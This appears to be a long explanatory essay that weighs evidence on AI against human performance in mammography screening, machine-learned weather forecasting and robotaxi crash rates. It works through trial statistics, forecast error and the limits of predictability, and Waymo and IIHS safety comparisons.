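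The details are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning the abnormal cells had not spread into surrounding tissue. The lowest-grade in situ tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless, were no more common in the AI group than in the other group.

### The 12% fall in interval cancers

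Many reports of the final results led instead with a 12% fall in interval cancers. AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and Hall (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*. The 12% comes from rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, including no change.

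The two counts differ by 11 cancers (82 against 93), and chance alone typically shifts the difference between counts of this size by about 13. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear 41% of the time. The trial would have needed more than five times as many women for a ratio of 0.88 to be statistically significant.

The same problem is worse in the subgroups. AusDoc also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). By the usual approximation, the confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.49 to 1.08, and Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively. There may well be a real reduction, since finding more small invasive tumours would probably prevent at least some interval cancers, but MASAI hasn't established one.

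The trial did establish non-inferiority. The largest worsening it would accept, set before it started, was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers, and the top of the confidence interval was just below that, at 18%. This is useful because AI triage removed the second radiologist from about 93% of scans, which raised the fear that more cancers would be missed. The result makes an increase in interval cancers of more than a fifth unlikely.

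MASAI has not yet produced any evidence about deaths. It also tested one AI system on one make of scanner, with 16 mostly very experienced radiologists, in a country with a low recall rate.

### PRAIM: AI in routine use

The German PRAIM study covered much more varied conditions, with 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, 12 sites and scanners from five manufacturers. Eisemann and colleagues compared examinations that at least one of the two radiologists read in Vara's AI viewer with those that neither did. The cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it, and the recall rate was about the same. If a radiologist passed a scan that the system had classified as highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

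PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some read the scans tagged "normal" in it and then switched to their old software for the difficult ones. This left more of the cancers in the group without AI. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the 17.6% increase appears only after the researchers weighted the data to compare similar scans read by the same pairs of radiologists, which required a change to their analysis plan. Their checks on the method look sound, but I put less weight on this figure than on MASAI's because it depends on a statistical correction for behaviour they had not expected.

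The extra cancers in PRAIM also differed in type from those in MASAI. PRAIM found one additional cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 per 1,000 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may or may not become dangerous. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious worry in PRAIM than in MASAI.

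PRAIM did not test AI reading alone, but Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that Vara tagged as normal, 56.7% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. Only 20 of the 1,679 cancers in the AI group were among the scans tagged normal. The share was higher in the group read without AI, at 25 of 1,202, so the tag may have made some readers less careful. The calculation does not include cancers that both the network and the radiologists missed.

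A Spanish team has since tried this arrangement in practice on 31,301 women. Radiologists did not read the low-risk scans in the AI strategy, which found more cancers and reduced workload, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

### AI reading alone

The best evidence directly comparing AI with human readers comes from Britain. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran a Google system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five National Health Service (NHS) screening services. They then used 39 months of records to see who had developed cancer.

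The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are lower than MASAI's because Kelly and colleagues also counted as misses the cancers found at the next screening round three years later. The AI caught 91.3% of the cancers found at the original screening. Its specificity was slightly lower than the first reader's, at 94.3% against 95.2%. Per 100,000 women, it would have flagged about 180 more who had cancer and recalled about 1,000 more in total. The AI also had higher sensitivity than the final decision of the two readers and arbitration together, but with more false alarms.

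The method understates the AI's performance in one way and overstates it in another. A cancer that only the AI flagged counts as a false alarm unless it was diagnosed within 39 months. But the AI gets credit for flagging any woman who later had cancer, even if it marked the wrong spot. It marked the precise lesion in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged. In a clinic, a recall for the wrong spot might not have led to a diagnosis.

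How AI compares with radiologists also depends on where the radiologists' results come from. According to *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI clearly beat radiologists in studies where they read a test set, but did only about as well as radiologists in studies that used their decisions from real screening. Radiologists seem to perform differently when they know they are being tested. A 2023 Swedish study also used real screening, and AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that AI alone was on a par with two radiologists.

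The AI's advantage in speed is less disputable. When Kelly and colleagues installed the system at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, it typically finished reading within 18 minutes of the scan, while the first human reading came about two days after the scan.

### New scanners and new populations

That London trial also went wrong because the team had set the threshold using scans from 2016, and the scans had changed by 2023. At one service the AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. At the other, the rates were 12.3% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team raised the thresholds, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

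The AI could still tell cancers from normal scans as well as before. A standard measure of this is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen scan with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen scan without it. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1. Counting only cancers found at that screening, the AUC was 0.98 in both the old and new data. But the scores had drifted upwards while their order stayed much the same, so a fixed threshold flagged too many healthy women. In the older data, the AI recalled 6.3% of women scanned on one Hologic machine and 10.9% of those scanned on its successor.

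Resetting a threshold is easy once someone notices the problem, but it's harder to know in advance how well a system will rank scans in a new programme. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis of work from 2015 to 2025, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for AI alone, but estimates that it could range from 0.73 to 0.96 in a new setting. Neither study year nor study design explained the spread. A human reader who moves to another hospital also has to adjust, but will probably notice within days that the images look different.

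### Is it just that radiologists get tired?

A radiologist presumably tires by the two-hundredth scan of the day. If radiologists get worse at detecting cancers over a long session, an effect called the vigilance decrement, much of the AI's advantage could simply be that software doesn't tire.

*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy for such a decline at 46 English screening centres. Normally both readers go through a batch of about 35 women in the same order, so if their attention fades, both are at their weakest on the same women. In half the batches, the researchers had the second reader reverse the order. Each reader would then be fresh for the scans that the other read when tired, and the pair should miss fewer cancers. Among 1,194,147 women, the pairs found cancer in 0.88% with opposite orders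 and 0.87% with the same order.

The reason was that readers were as likely to find a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first, so there was no decline to remedy. The recall rate fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over the same stretch, so readers raised fewer false alarms. Batches of 40 take only 20 to 30 minutes, which might be too short for fatigue to show. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, therefore followed the same readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. Sensitivity still held steady, recalls kept falling, and the average time per case dropped from 74 seconds to 55.

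The one contrary result comes from Norwegian records covering 610,104 women, in which detection fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases. That study was observational, and radiologists may have moved difficult cases around. Even if the decline is real, eliminating it would raise detection over those cases by less than 5%, compared with the 29% increase that MASAI found. Fatigue within a session therefore explains little, if any, of the AI's advantage. But the English readers chose their own pace and breaks, and nobody measured how tired they were at the end of a long week.

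A better explanation is that radiologists and neural networks miss different cancers. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with the AI, the mixed pair found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but missed 40 that they had found. Two radiologists with similar training are more likely to miss the same cancers.

### Future cancers in normal scans

Some of the women the AI flags are diagnosed with cancer only later. In the British data, Google's system flagged 25.0% of the women who later had an interval cancer and 25.1% of those whose cancer was found at the next round three years later. The readers had cleared all of these women. In somewhat more than half of the cases it flagged, the AI had marked the exact place where the tumour later appeared, so it had probably detected an early sign. In the others, it may have responded to a feature of the breast that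 makes cancer more likely, or flagged the woman by chance.

High scores on normal scans are mostly false alarms, at least in the short run. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* covers 129,385 Norwegian examinations, with 739 cancers found at screening and 208 interval cancers. The top 5% of scores would be about 6,500 examinations. Even if all 947 cancers were among them, at least 85% of those examinations would have no cancer found at screening or before the next round. The researchers easily found women with high scores who stayed free of cancer for up to six years.

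Such scores are therefore better suited to deciding who gets extra attention than to diagnosing anyone. Mirai, an open-source network trained on hundreds of thousands of mammograms paired with later outcomes, estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next few years. HospiMedica's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup* describes a clinic that ran Mirai on more than 4,100 screening mammograms. It rated 525 women (12.7%) as high risk, and the clinic used the ratings to decide who should have further imaging the same day. There is no human score to compare with Mirai's, because radiologists judge whether a cancer is visible now and are not asked to rank normal scans by future cancer risk.

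## Weather forecasting: learned patterns and the limits of prediction

A learned weather model takes several million numbers that describe the atmosphere now and predicts several million more that describe it six hours later. Its output is much larger than the single score a network produces from a mammogram, but the method is still pattern recognition, learned from decades of past weather.

### How a learned model steps forward

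Conventional forecasts come from a physical simulation. A computer divides the atmosphere into boxes, stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each, and uses the equations of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how every box changes over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the end of the forecast, which can take thousands of steps. Scientists work out separate, approximate rules for anything smaller than a box, such as a single thundercloud.

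Learned models such as GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, have no such equations. The numbers below describe a small version of GraphCast that Vonich and Hakim (2025) used in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. Its grid points are about 110 kilometres apart at the equator.

1. The model reads two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, which together show how the weather is changing. Each state has six quantities, such as temperature and humidity, at 13 heights and five more near the surface. Over 65,160 grid points, that makes about 5.4 million numbers.
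2. An encoder combines the numbers from neighbouring grid points into a coarser mesh.
3. Sixteen layers pass information across the mesh, so that low pressure over Ireland can affect the predicted wind over Denmark.
4. A decoder converts the result back into grid-point values for six hours later.
5. The model takes its own output as the new input and repeats the process. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

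Training adjusts the network's 36.7 million parameters much as it does for mammograms, except that the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted atmosphere and the real one. GraphCast learned from the weather of 1979 to 2015. Each forecast step starts from the previous step's output, so small errors build up. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) explains that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) therefore trains its own model, AIFS, in two phases. In the second, AIFS has to forecast from its own predictions up to 72 hours ahead.

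James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, told Michigan Public (2025) that AI weather models find patterns too subtle for a person to extract from historical records. But the models still rely on physics indirectly, because most of their training data come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physical simulation. Each new forecast also starts from an analysis, a similar estimate of the atmosphere's present state.

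Forecasters need to know how likely each outcome is, so weather services run an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts that differ slightly. Many newer learned models create the differences by injecting random noise. Their training minimises the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which for an ensemble is:

CRPS = average distance of members from the outcome − ½ × average distance between members

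Suppose the temperature turns out to be 22°C. A single forecast of 24°C scores 2, where lower is better. In an ensemble of 20°C and 24°C, both members are also off by 2, but the score subtracts half the average distance between members (2, counting each member's zero distance from itself), which leaves 1. The score therefore rewards forecasts that express uncertainty when it is justified.

### The human baseline is a simulation and its users

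No unaided person could predict the wind over the whole Atlantic days ahead, so learned models compete with simulations that scientists have improved for decades and with forecasters who compare several simulations. Specialists at the National Hurricane Center, for example, consult many models before issuing an official forecast for each storm every six hours.

Since 2025 those have included AI models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes how its model helped the centre predict Hurricane Melissa's rapid strengthening and landfall in Jamaica in October 2025. Forecasters therefore produce the official forecast with AI assistance, and a model that beats it has beaten people who could often see that model's own prediction.

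### Skill, speed and energy

GraphCast makes one forecast at a time, while its successor GenCast produces an ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's CRPS, a measure of error in probabilistic forecasts, was 17% lower than the physics ensemble's, and that of WeatherNext 2, a later Google model, was 25% lower. But a simple statistical correction lowered the physics ensemble's own CRPS by 14%, so much of the learned models' advantage may come from removing systematic errors.

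ECMWF has used AI for its routine forecasts since 2025. It runs the AIFS ensemble alongside its physics-based ensemble, and the current version produces 51 15-day forecasts four times a day, according to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS 2.0*. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports that the AI ensemble was up to 25% better than the physics-based one when it went into service in July 2025. It was worse at some higher altitudes, including for temperature at a pressure of 100 hectopascals, roughly 16 kilometres up. Its grid was also coarser, at 31 kilometres compared with 9 for the physics-based ensemble.

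The throughput advantage is much larger. AIFS produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the simulation and uses about a thousandth of the energy, by ECMWF's estimate. According to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, it needs one graphics chip for less than a minute. But the analysis that each forecast starts from still requires the physical simulation.

Google's current model, WeatherNext 3, reduces that dependence. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *WeatherNext 3* that the latest available analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old. The model also uses satellite images that are about an hour old, and it makes a new 64-member forecast every hour. It predicts temperature and humidity near the ground on a 5-kilometre grid.

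Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports that the CRPS for rain improved by up to 60% early in the forecast. That improvement was measured against a satellite-based rainfall dataset on which the model had trained. Against rain gauges, the improvement was up to 10%, which is probably closer to what people using the forecast would notice.

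### Hurricanes in 2025 and 2026

Hurricane forecasts allow an unusually direct comparison between humans and models, because the National Hurricane Center scores its forecasters and the models on the same storms. The table gives average errors in the predicted position of Atlantic storms in 2025, taken from *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) and converted to kilometres. The blend is a weighted combination of several models that corrects for their past errors.

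| Days ahead | Official forecast | Google DeepMind | Blend of models | European physics model | American physics model | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 km | 49 km | 58 km | 70 km | 85 km | 170 |
| 2 | 91 km | 77 km | 97 km | 121 km | 146 km | 135 |
| 3 | 151 km | 123 km | 162 km | 190 km | 238 km | 103 |
| 4 | 211 km | 207 km | 219 km | 234 km | 410 km | 78 |
| 5 | 312 km | 321 km | 301 km | 323 km | 671 km | 59 |

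Three days ahead, Google's forecast error was 18% smaller than the forecasters' and 35% smaller than the European simulation's. At five days, this advantage had disappeared. The five-day figures are the least certain because they come from 59 forecasts of a few storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors.

Google DeepMind says its model provides an extra day of warning, based on storms from 2023 and 2024. The 2025 results support this relative to the European simulation, whose error at two days was about the same as Google's at three. The gain over the official forecast was smaller, at about nine hours. Google's error reached 123 kilometres at three days, and the forecasters' reached it after about 63 hours.

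The AI had no clear lead in predicting a storm's strength. In the Atlantic, the official forecast beat every model at 12 and 96 hours and was about as accurate as Google's model at other lead times. In the eastern Pacific, physics-based hurricane models were more accurate than Google's from 60 hours onwards. Those models simulate a storm's core on a fine grid. Google's uses a 28-kilometre grid, and its developers cannot yet fully explain how it gets its results at that resolution.

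The 2026 season has strengthened the evidence for AI forecasts of hurricane tracks. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) gives preliminary results up to 6 September, in which the five-day track errors of Google's model were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's. The two were about equally accurate on storm strength, and the blend of models did best. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific. *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reports that the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and ten hurricanes over the whole season, while only one Atlantic storm became a hurricane.

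That storm, Isaias, struck Florida in October. It is only one case, but Google's forecast was impressive. Three days ahead, its model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the European and American physics ensembles were at least a day late and too far west (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*).

Other learned models do not necessarily have the strengths of Google's model. ECMWF's AI model predicted storm tracks well in 2025, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than a simple estimate from historical averages. ECMWF has since added a correction that cut those errors to a third of their original size when applied to the 2025 storms.

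Average error also doesn't measure how steady a forecast is. Models can shift a predicted track back and forth every few hours, and Lowry describes how the National Hurricane Center deliberately gives up some accuracy to avoid this. Google's model had the smallest track errors for Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, but early on its predicted track shifted far more than the official forecast did. An official deciding whether to evacuate an island may reasonably prefer the steadier forecast.

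### Record-breaking weather

Until recently, record-breaking weather seemed to be a clear weakness of learned models. A global study by Zhang and colleagues found that these models predicted too few record temperatures and winds, and underestimated the records that did occur. Physics-based forecasts did better, especially for heat.

Learning from past examples could make a neural network less accurate at forecasting record-breaking weather. A record is more extreme than any earlier example for that place and season, so the network has to extrapolate. The equations of motion are the same at 42°C as at 32°C, but a pattern fitted to past data may not hold beyond the range of that data.

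The other cause is the squared-error penalty. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of a record 42°C and a 90% chance of 34°C. The forecast with the lowest average squared error is the mean, 0.1 × 42 + 0.9 × 34 = 34.8°C. A model that has learned the odds perfectly will therefore never forecast the record. A physical simulation produces one possible course of the weather, so it will sometimes reach 42°C.

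Wessel and colleagues argue that this difference explains much of the earlier result, because Zhang and colleagues mainly compared averaged AI forecasts with a single run of a physical model. Looking only at days that broke a record also favours whichever forecast tends to predict higher temperatures, just as counting only detected cancers would favour a screening programme that recalled everyone.

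They therefore compared ensembles, and defined a record as a temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for the same place, month and hour.

| Forecasts of record heat over land, 2022 | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble with statistical correction | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in probability forecasts, 3 days ahead | Baseline | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every ensemble member | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

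The learned models gave more accurate probabilities and missed far fewer records than the raw physics ensemble. The statistical correction eliminated the difference in missed records but predicted records too often, so its probabilities were less accurate.

The result depends partly on which temperature dataset is used as the reference. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis, which had 795,818 record values in 2022. The ERA5 reanalysis had 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. Measured against ERA5, the physics ensemble gave better probabilities for records three days ahead. Measured against weather stations, which are a more independent check, the learned models again did better, by 7% and 10%. They also missed fewer records, but still missed about half.

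The most recent evidence on heat favours AI, but it covers only one year and one variable, and the physics ensemble has since moved to a finer grid. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether learned models can predict hurricanes or rainfall more extreme than any in the historical record. Predicting a temperature that breaks the record by half a degree also requires much less extrapolation than predicting one that breaks it by five degrees.

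### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Even a perfect model would need perfect measurements to forecast indefinitely. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of simplified weather by typing in numbers from a printout, which showed only three of the six decimal places held in the computer's memory. The new run followed the old one at first but ended up completely different. Systems in which tiny differences grow like this are called chaotic, and the phenomenon is popularly known as the butterfly effect.

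If an error doubles every T days, then:

error after t days = initial error × 2^(t/T)

A forecast remains useful until its error reaches some tolerable size, so:

useful horizon = T × log₂(tolerable error ÷ initial error)

Measurements ten times better add T × log₂ 10, or about 3.3T days, however good the measurements already were.

Vonich and Hakim estimated GraphCast's error-doubling time, T, by running pairs of forecasts from almost identical starting states. The differences shrank at first, then doubled about once a day. If an error can grow to 100 times its initial size before the forecast becomes useless, T = 1 day gives a horizon of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 days. Measurements ten times more accurate would extend the horizon to about 10 days, but adding ten days would require measurements 1,024 times more accurate.

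The hurricane results give a slightly longer doubling time. The average track error of Google's model rose from 49 kilometres after one day to 207 after four, so it doubled every 1.4 days. At that rate, making the starting error ten times smaller adds 4.8 days to the forecast. This is only a rough check, because the track error includes errors from the model itself as well as from the starting state.

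### Is two weeks a hard limit?

The formula sets no limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach, because halving the initial error always adds T days. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere does have such a limit, because smaller errors grow faster. An error in the position of a single cloud might double within an hour, so removing it would extend the forecast very little.

Suppose an error takes five days to spread from large storm systems to the whole globe, and each step from one scale to the next takes 63% as long when the scales are half the size, as a standard theory of turbulence implies. An error that starts at a very small scale then takes 5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + … days to spoil the whole forecast. This sum never exceeds about 13.5 days, however small the starting scale. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how forecasts could have a limit of about two weeks no matter how good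 the measurements were.

The two-week limit on weather forecasting predates Lorenz's 1969 model. Vonich and Hakim trace it to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early simulation in which errors doubled in five days. Critics have since pointed out that Lorenz's model left out important atmospheric processes, and Lorenz accepted this. Newer simulations put the limit somewhat higher, at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

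Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast to challenge the limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted. They ran forecasts from 732 past states of the atmosphere in 2020 and compared each one with the weather that followed. They calculated how a small change in each starting number would alter the error, adjusted the numbers to reduce it, and repeated the process many times. The adjustments were about as large as normal measurement errors, yet they cut the ten-day forecast error by 86%. For 61 of the cases, they optimised the starting numbers over 32 days. Those forecasts stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and retained some skill until day 33.

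The method needs next month's weather to work out today's starting state, so this was not forecasting in the ordinary sense. Vonich and Hakim wanted to show that some starting states keep a forecast close to the real atmosphere for a month. If small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks, no such state should exist.

The adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. The error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast, so much of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

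Their follow-up experiments strengthened the objection. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) kept the starting state fixed and adjusted the model separately for each of 36 forecasts. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Changing only 90,112 parameters, a quarter of one per cent of the model's total, cut the error at day ten by 86%.

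A good fit to past weather does not show whether forecast errors came from the starting state or the model. When Vonich and Hakim accepted only those changes to the starting state that also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast, GraphCast's gain fell from 79% to 31%. They now say that possible overfitting makes them less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on prediction.

Learned models also seem to lack the rapid early growth of very small errors on which Lorenz's argument depends. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales, but that the models reproduced this early growth poorly. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather have the same weakness. If small errors in the real atmosphere do grow that fast, these models make it look more predictable than it is.

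Vonich and Hakim suggest another interpretation, that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems, so a model can leave out the errors' rapid growth without much harm. Learned models' success at ordinary forecasts is consistent with this, but those forecasts mostly cover the first two weeks, when some skill is possible under either interpretation. The version of GraphCast in these experiments also cannot represent individual thunderstorms, where much of the fastest error growth begins.

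## Driving: sustained attention on the road

A driver spends most of a journey watching for hazards that rarely appear, but has to be ready when one does. People do this unevenly, because they get tired, look at their phones and sometimes drink. Software does none of these things, so driving is a natural place to look for an endurance advantage. Robotaxis (taxis with no human driver) have now covered enough miles in American cities for a comparison with human drivers, although the comparison measures crashes, not attention itself.

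### How attention fades on a long watch

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how the British psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, the Clock Test, in which a pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally jumped a double step. Volunteers watched the pointer for two hours and reported the double steps. Their accuracy dropped by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

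Later experiments found that the decline is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind, reports that it can begin within the first few minutes of a very demanding task. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the research.

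On some tasks, performance declines little or not at all over time. Volunteers who monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once performed steadily for hours, though they missed signals throughout. Performance also held steady among people who had practised a task until it became automatic, and among the English radiologists who read mammograms in long sessions. Driving is a well-practised skill with constant steering and feedback, so Mackworth's figures don't apply directly to it.

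Psychologists also disagree about what declines. Suppose a watcher first catches 85% of signals and raises a false alarm on 5% of other events, then an hour later catches only 75%. A standard measure of the ability to tell signals from other events is:

d′ = z(share of signals caught) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. At the start d′ is 2.68. If false alarms have fallen to 2.5% an hour later, d′ is 2.63, so the watcher sees almost as well as before but has become more reluctant to report signals. If false alarms are still at 5%, d′ has dropped to 2.32 and the watcher has become worse at seeing the signals. Alternatively, the watcher may have stopped looking for part of the time. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology,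 but its cause is still unsettled after more than 75 years.

### How many crashes come from inattention

In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020) sorted more than 5,000 US crashes from 2005 to 2007 by the mistakes that led to them. Federal investigators had recorded detailed causes for each crash. All three researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund.

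In IIHS's (2020) summary, errors of sensing and perceiving, such as distraction, poor visibility and noticing a hazard too late, were the only cause of 23% of the crashes. Incapacitation, which covers alcohol, drugs, illness and falling asleep, accounted for another 10%. The categories are too broad to give separate shares for distraction, drowsiness and alcohol. The data also predate the spread of smartphones, so distraction may well cause more crashes now.

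Most of the remaining crashes involved other mistakes, such as driving too fast for the conditions, following too closely or swerving badly. The researchers concluded that self-driving cars would prevent only about a third of crashes if they saw better than people and never became incapacitated but otherwise drove like them.

### The Insurance Institute's comparison

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, July 2026), an IIHS study, provides the best independent evidence on driverless cars. It compares human drivers with robotaxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the standard scale of driving automation, so they drive without human supervision under specified conditions, such as within a particular area.

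Crash reports for people and robotaxis are not alike. People fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injury. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to federal regulators, including a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. The researchers made the two sets of reports comparable in four steps:

1. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 incidents.
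2. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, involved a human at the wheel, weren't really crashes or lacked a usable description. This left 736.
3. They read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. The answer was yes or maybe for 159.
4. They selected the crashes of Waymo cars with no human driver, which left 64.

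Those cars had driven 49.957 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in about 222 billion miles. Both totals exclude freeways, where Waymo didn't yet operate without a driver.

Waymo: 64 ÷ 49.957 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 ÷ 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. Chance typically shifts a count of 64 by about its square root, 8, so a 95% range is roughly 48 to 80 crashes. That is 0.97 to 1.60 crashes per million miles, or 61% to 76% below the human rate. The published interval is almost the same, at 60% to 75%.

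Judging which crashes were serious enough to report adds more uncertainty than chance does. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were a clear "yes", and counting those alone would put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents, and counting all of them regardless of severity would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate. But about 203 of the 372 would have to be serious enough to report for Waymo to match the human rate, more than three times as many as the researchers found. The researchers could therefore be wrong about dozens of cases and Waymo's rate would still be lower.

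| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

We can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure because Waymo had only two crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. Even in San Francisco, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 4% to 56% below the human rate.

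### Hitting and being hit from behind

In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate only 40% below the human one. The two rates are equal for human drivers, because every rear-end crash between them involves one car that hits and one that is hit.

The driver behind can usually prevent a rear-end crash by watching the road and leaving enough space. Waymo's software almost always prevented one when its car was behind. Its advantage over human drivers was much smaller when a person was behind and the Waymo car depended on that person's attention. This pattern fits the idea that much of the benefit came from steady attention, but a longer following distance would produce the same pattern even if the software were no more attentive than a human driver.

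The numbers of crashes are small. The 95% interval for hitting others runs from 63% to 98% lower, while the interval for being hit runs from 65% lower to 3% higher. There is at least no sign that abrupt braking makes people run into these cars more often than into each other.

Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. That suggests Waymo cars very rarely cause crashes, though the judgement relies on descriptions submitted by the company, often partly redacted.

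### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's own comparison, as updated in September 2026, covered 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June. By this count, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The second figure compares about three crashes with the 58 expected at the human rate. Because three is such a small count, the 95% confidence interval for that reduction is roughly 85% to 99%.

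| Type of crash with an injury | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% fewer |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% fewer |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% fewer |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the injury crashes expected at human rates. The company doesn't separate hitting from being hit in these totals, but if the pattern in the IIHS study has continued, most of them happened because someone else failed to stop.

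Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to crash rates in the parts of each city where its cars drive most. In Phoenix, Waymo puts the human rate at 1.95 injury crashes per million miles and IIHS puts it at 1.33, a difference that the correction for unreported crashes explains on its own. In San Francisco, Waymo's figure is 6.71 and IIHS's is 1.27, a gap far too large for that correction to explain.

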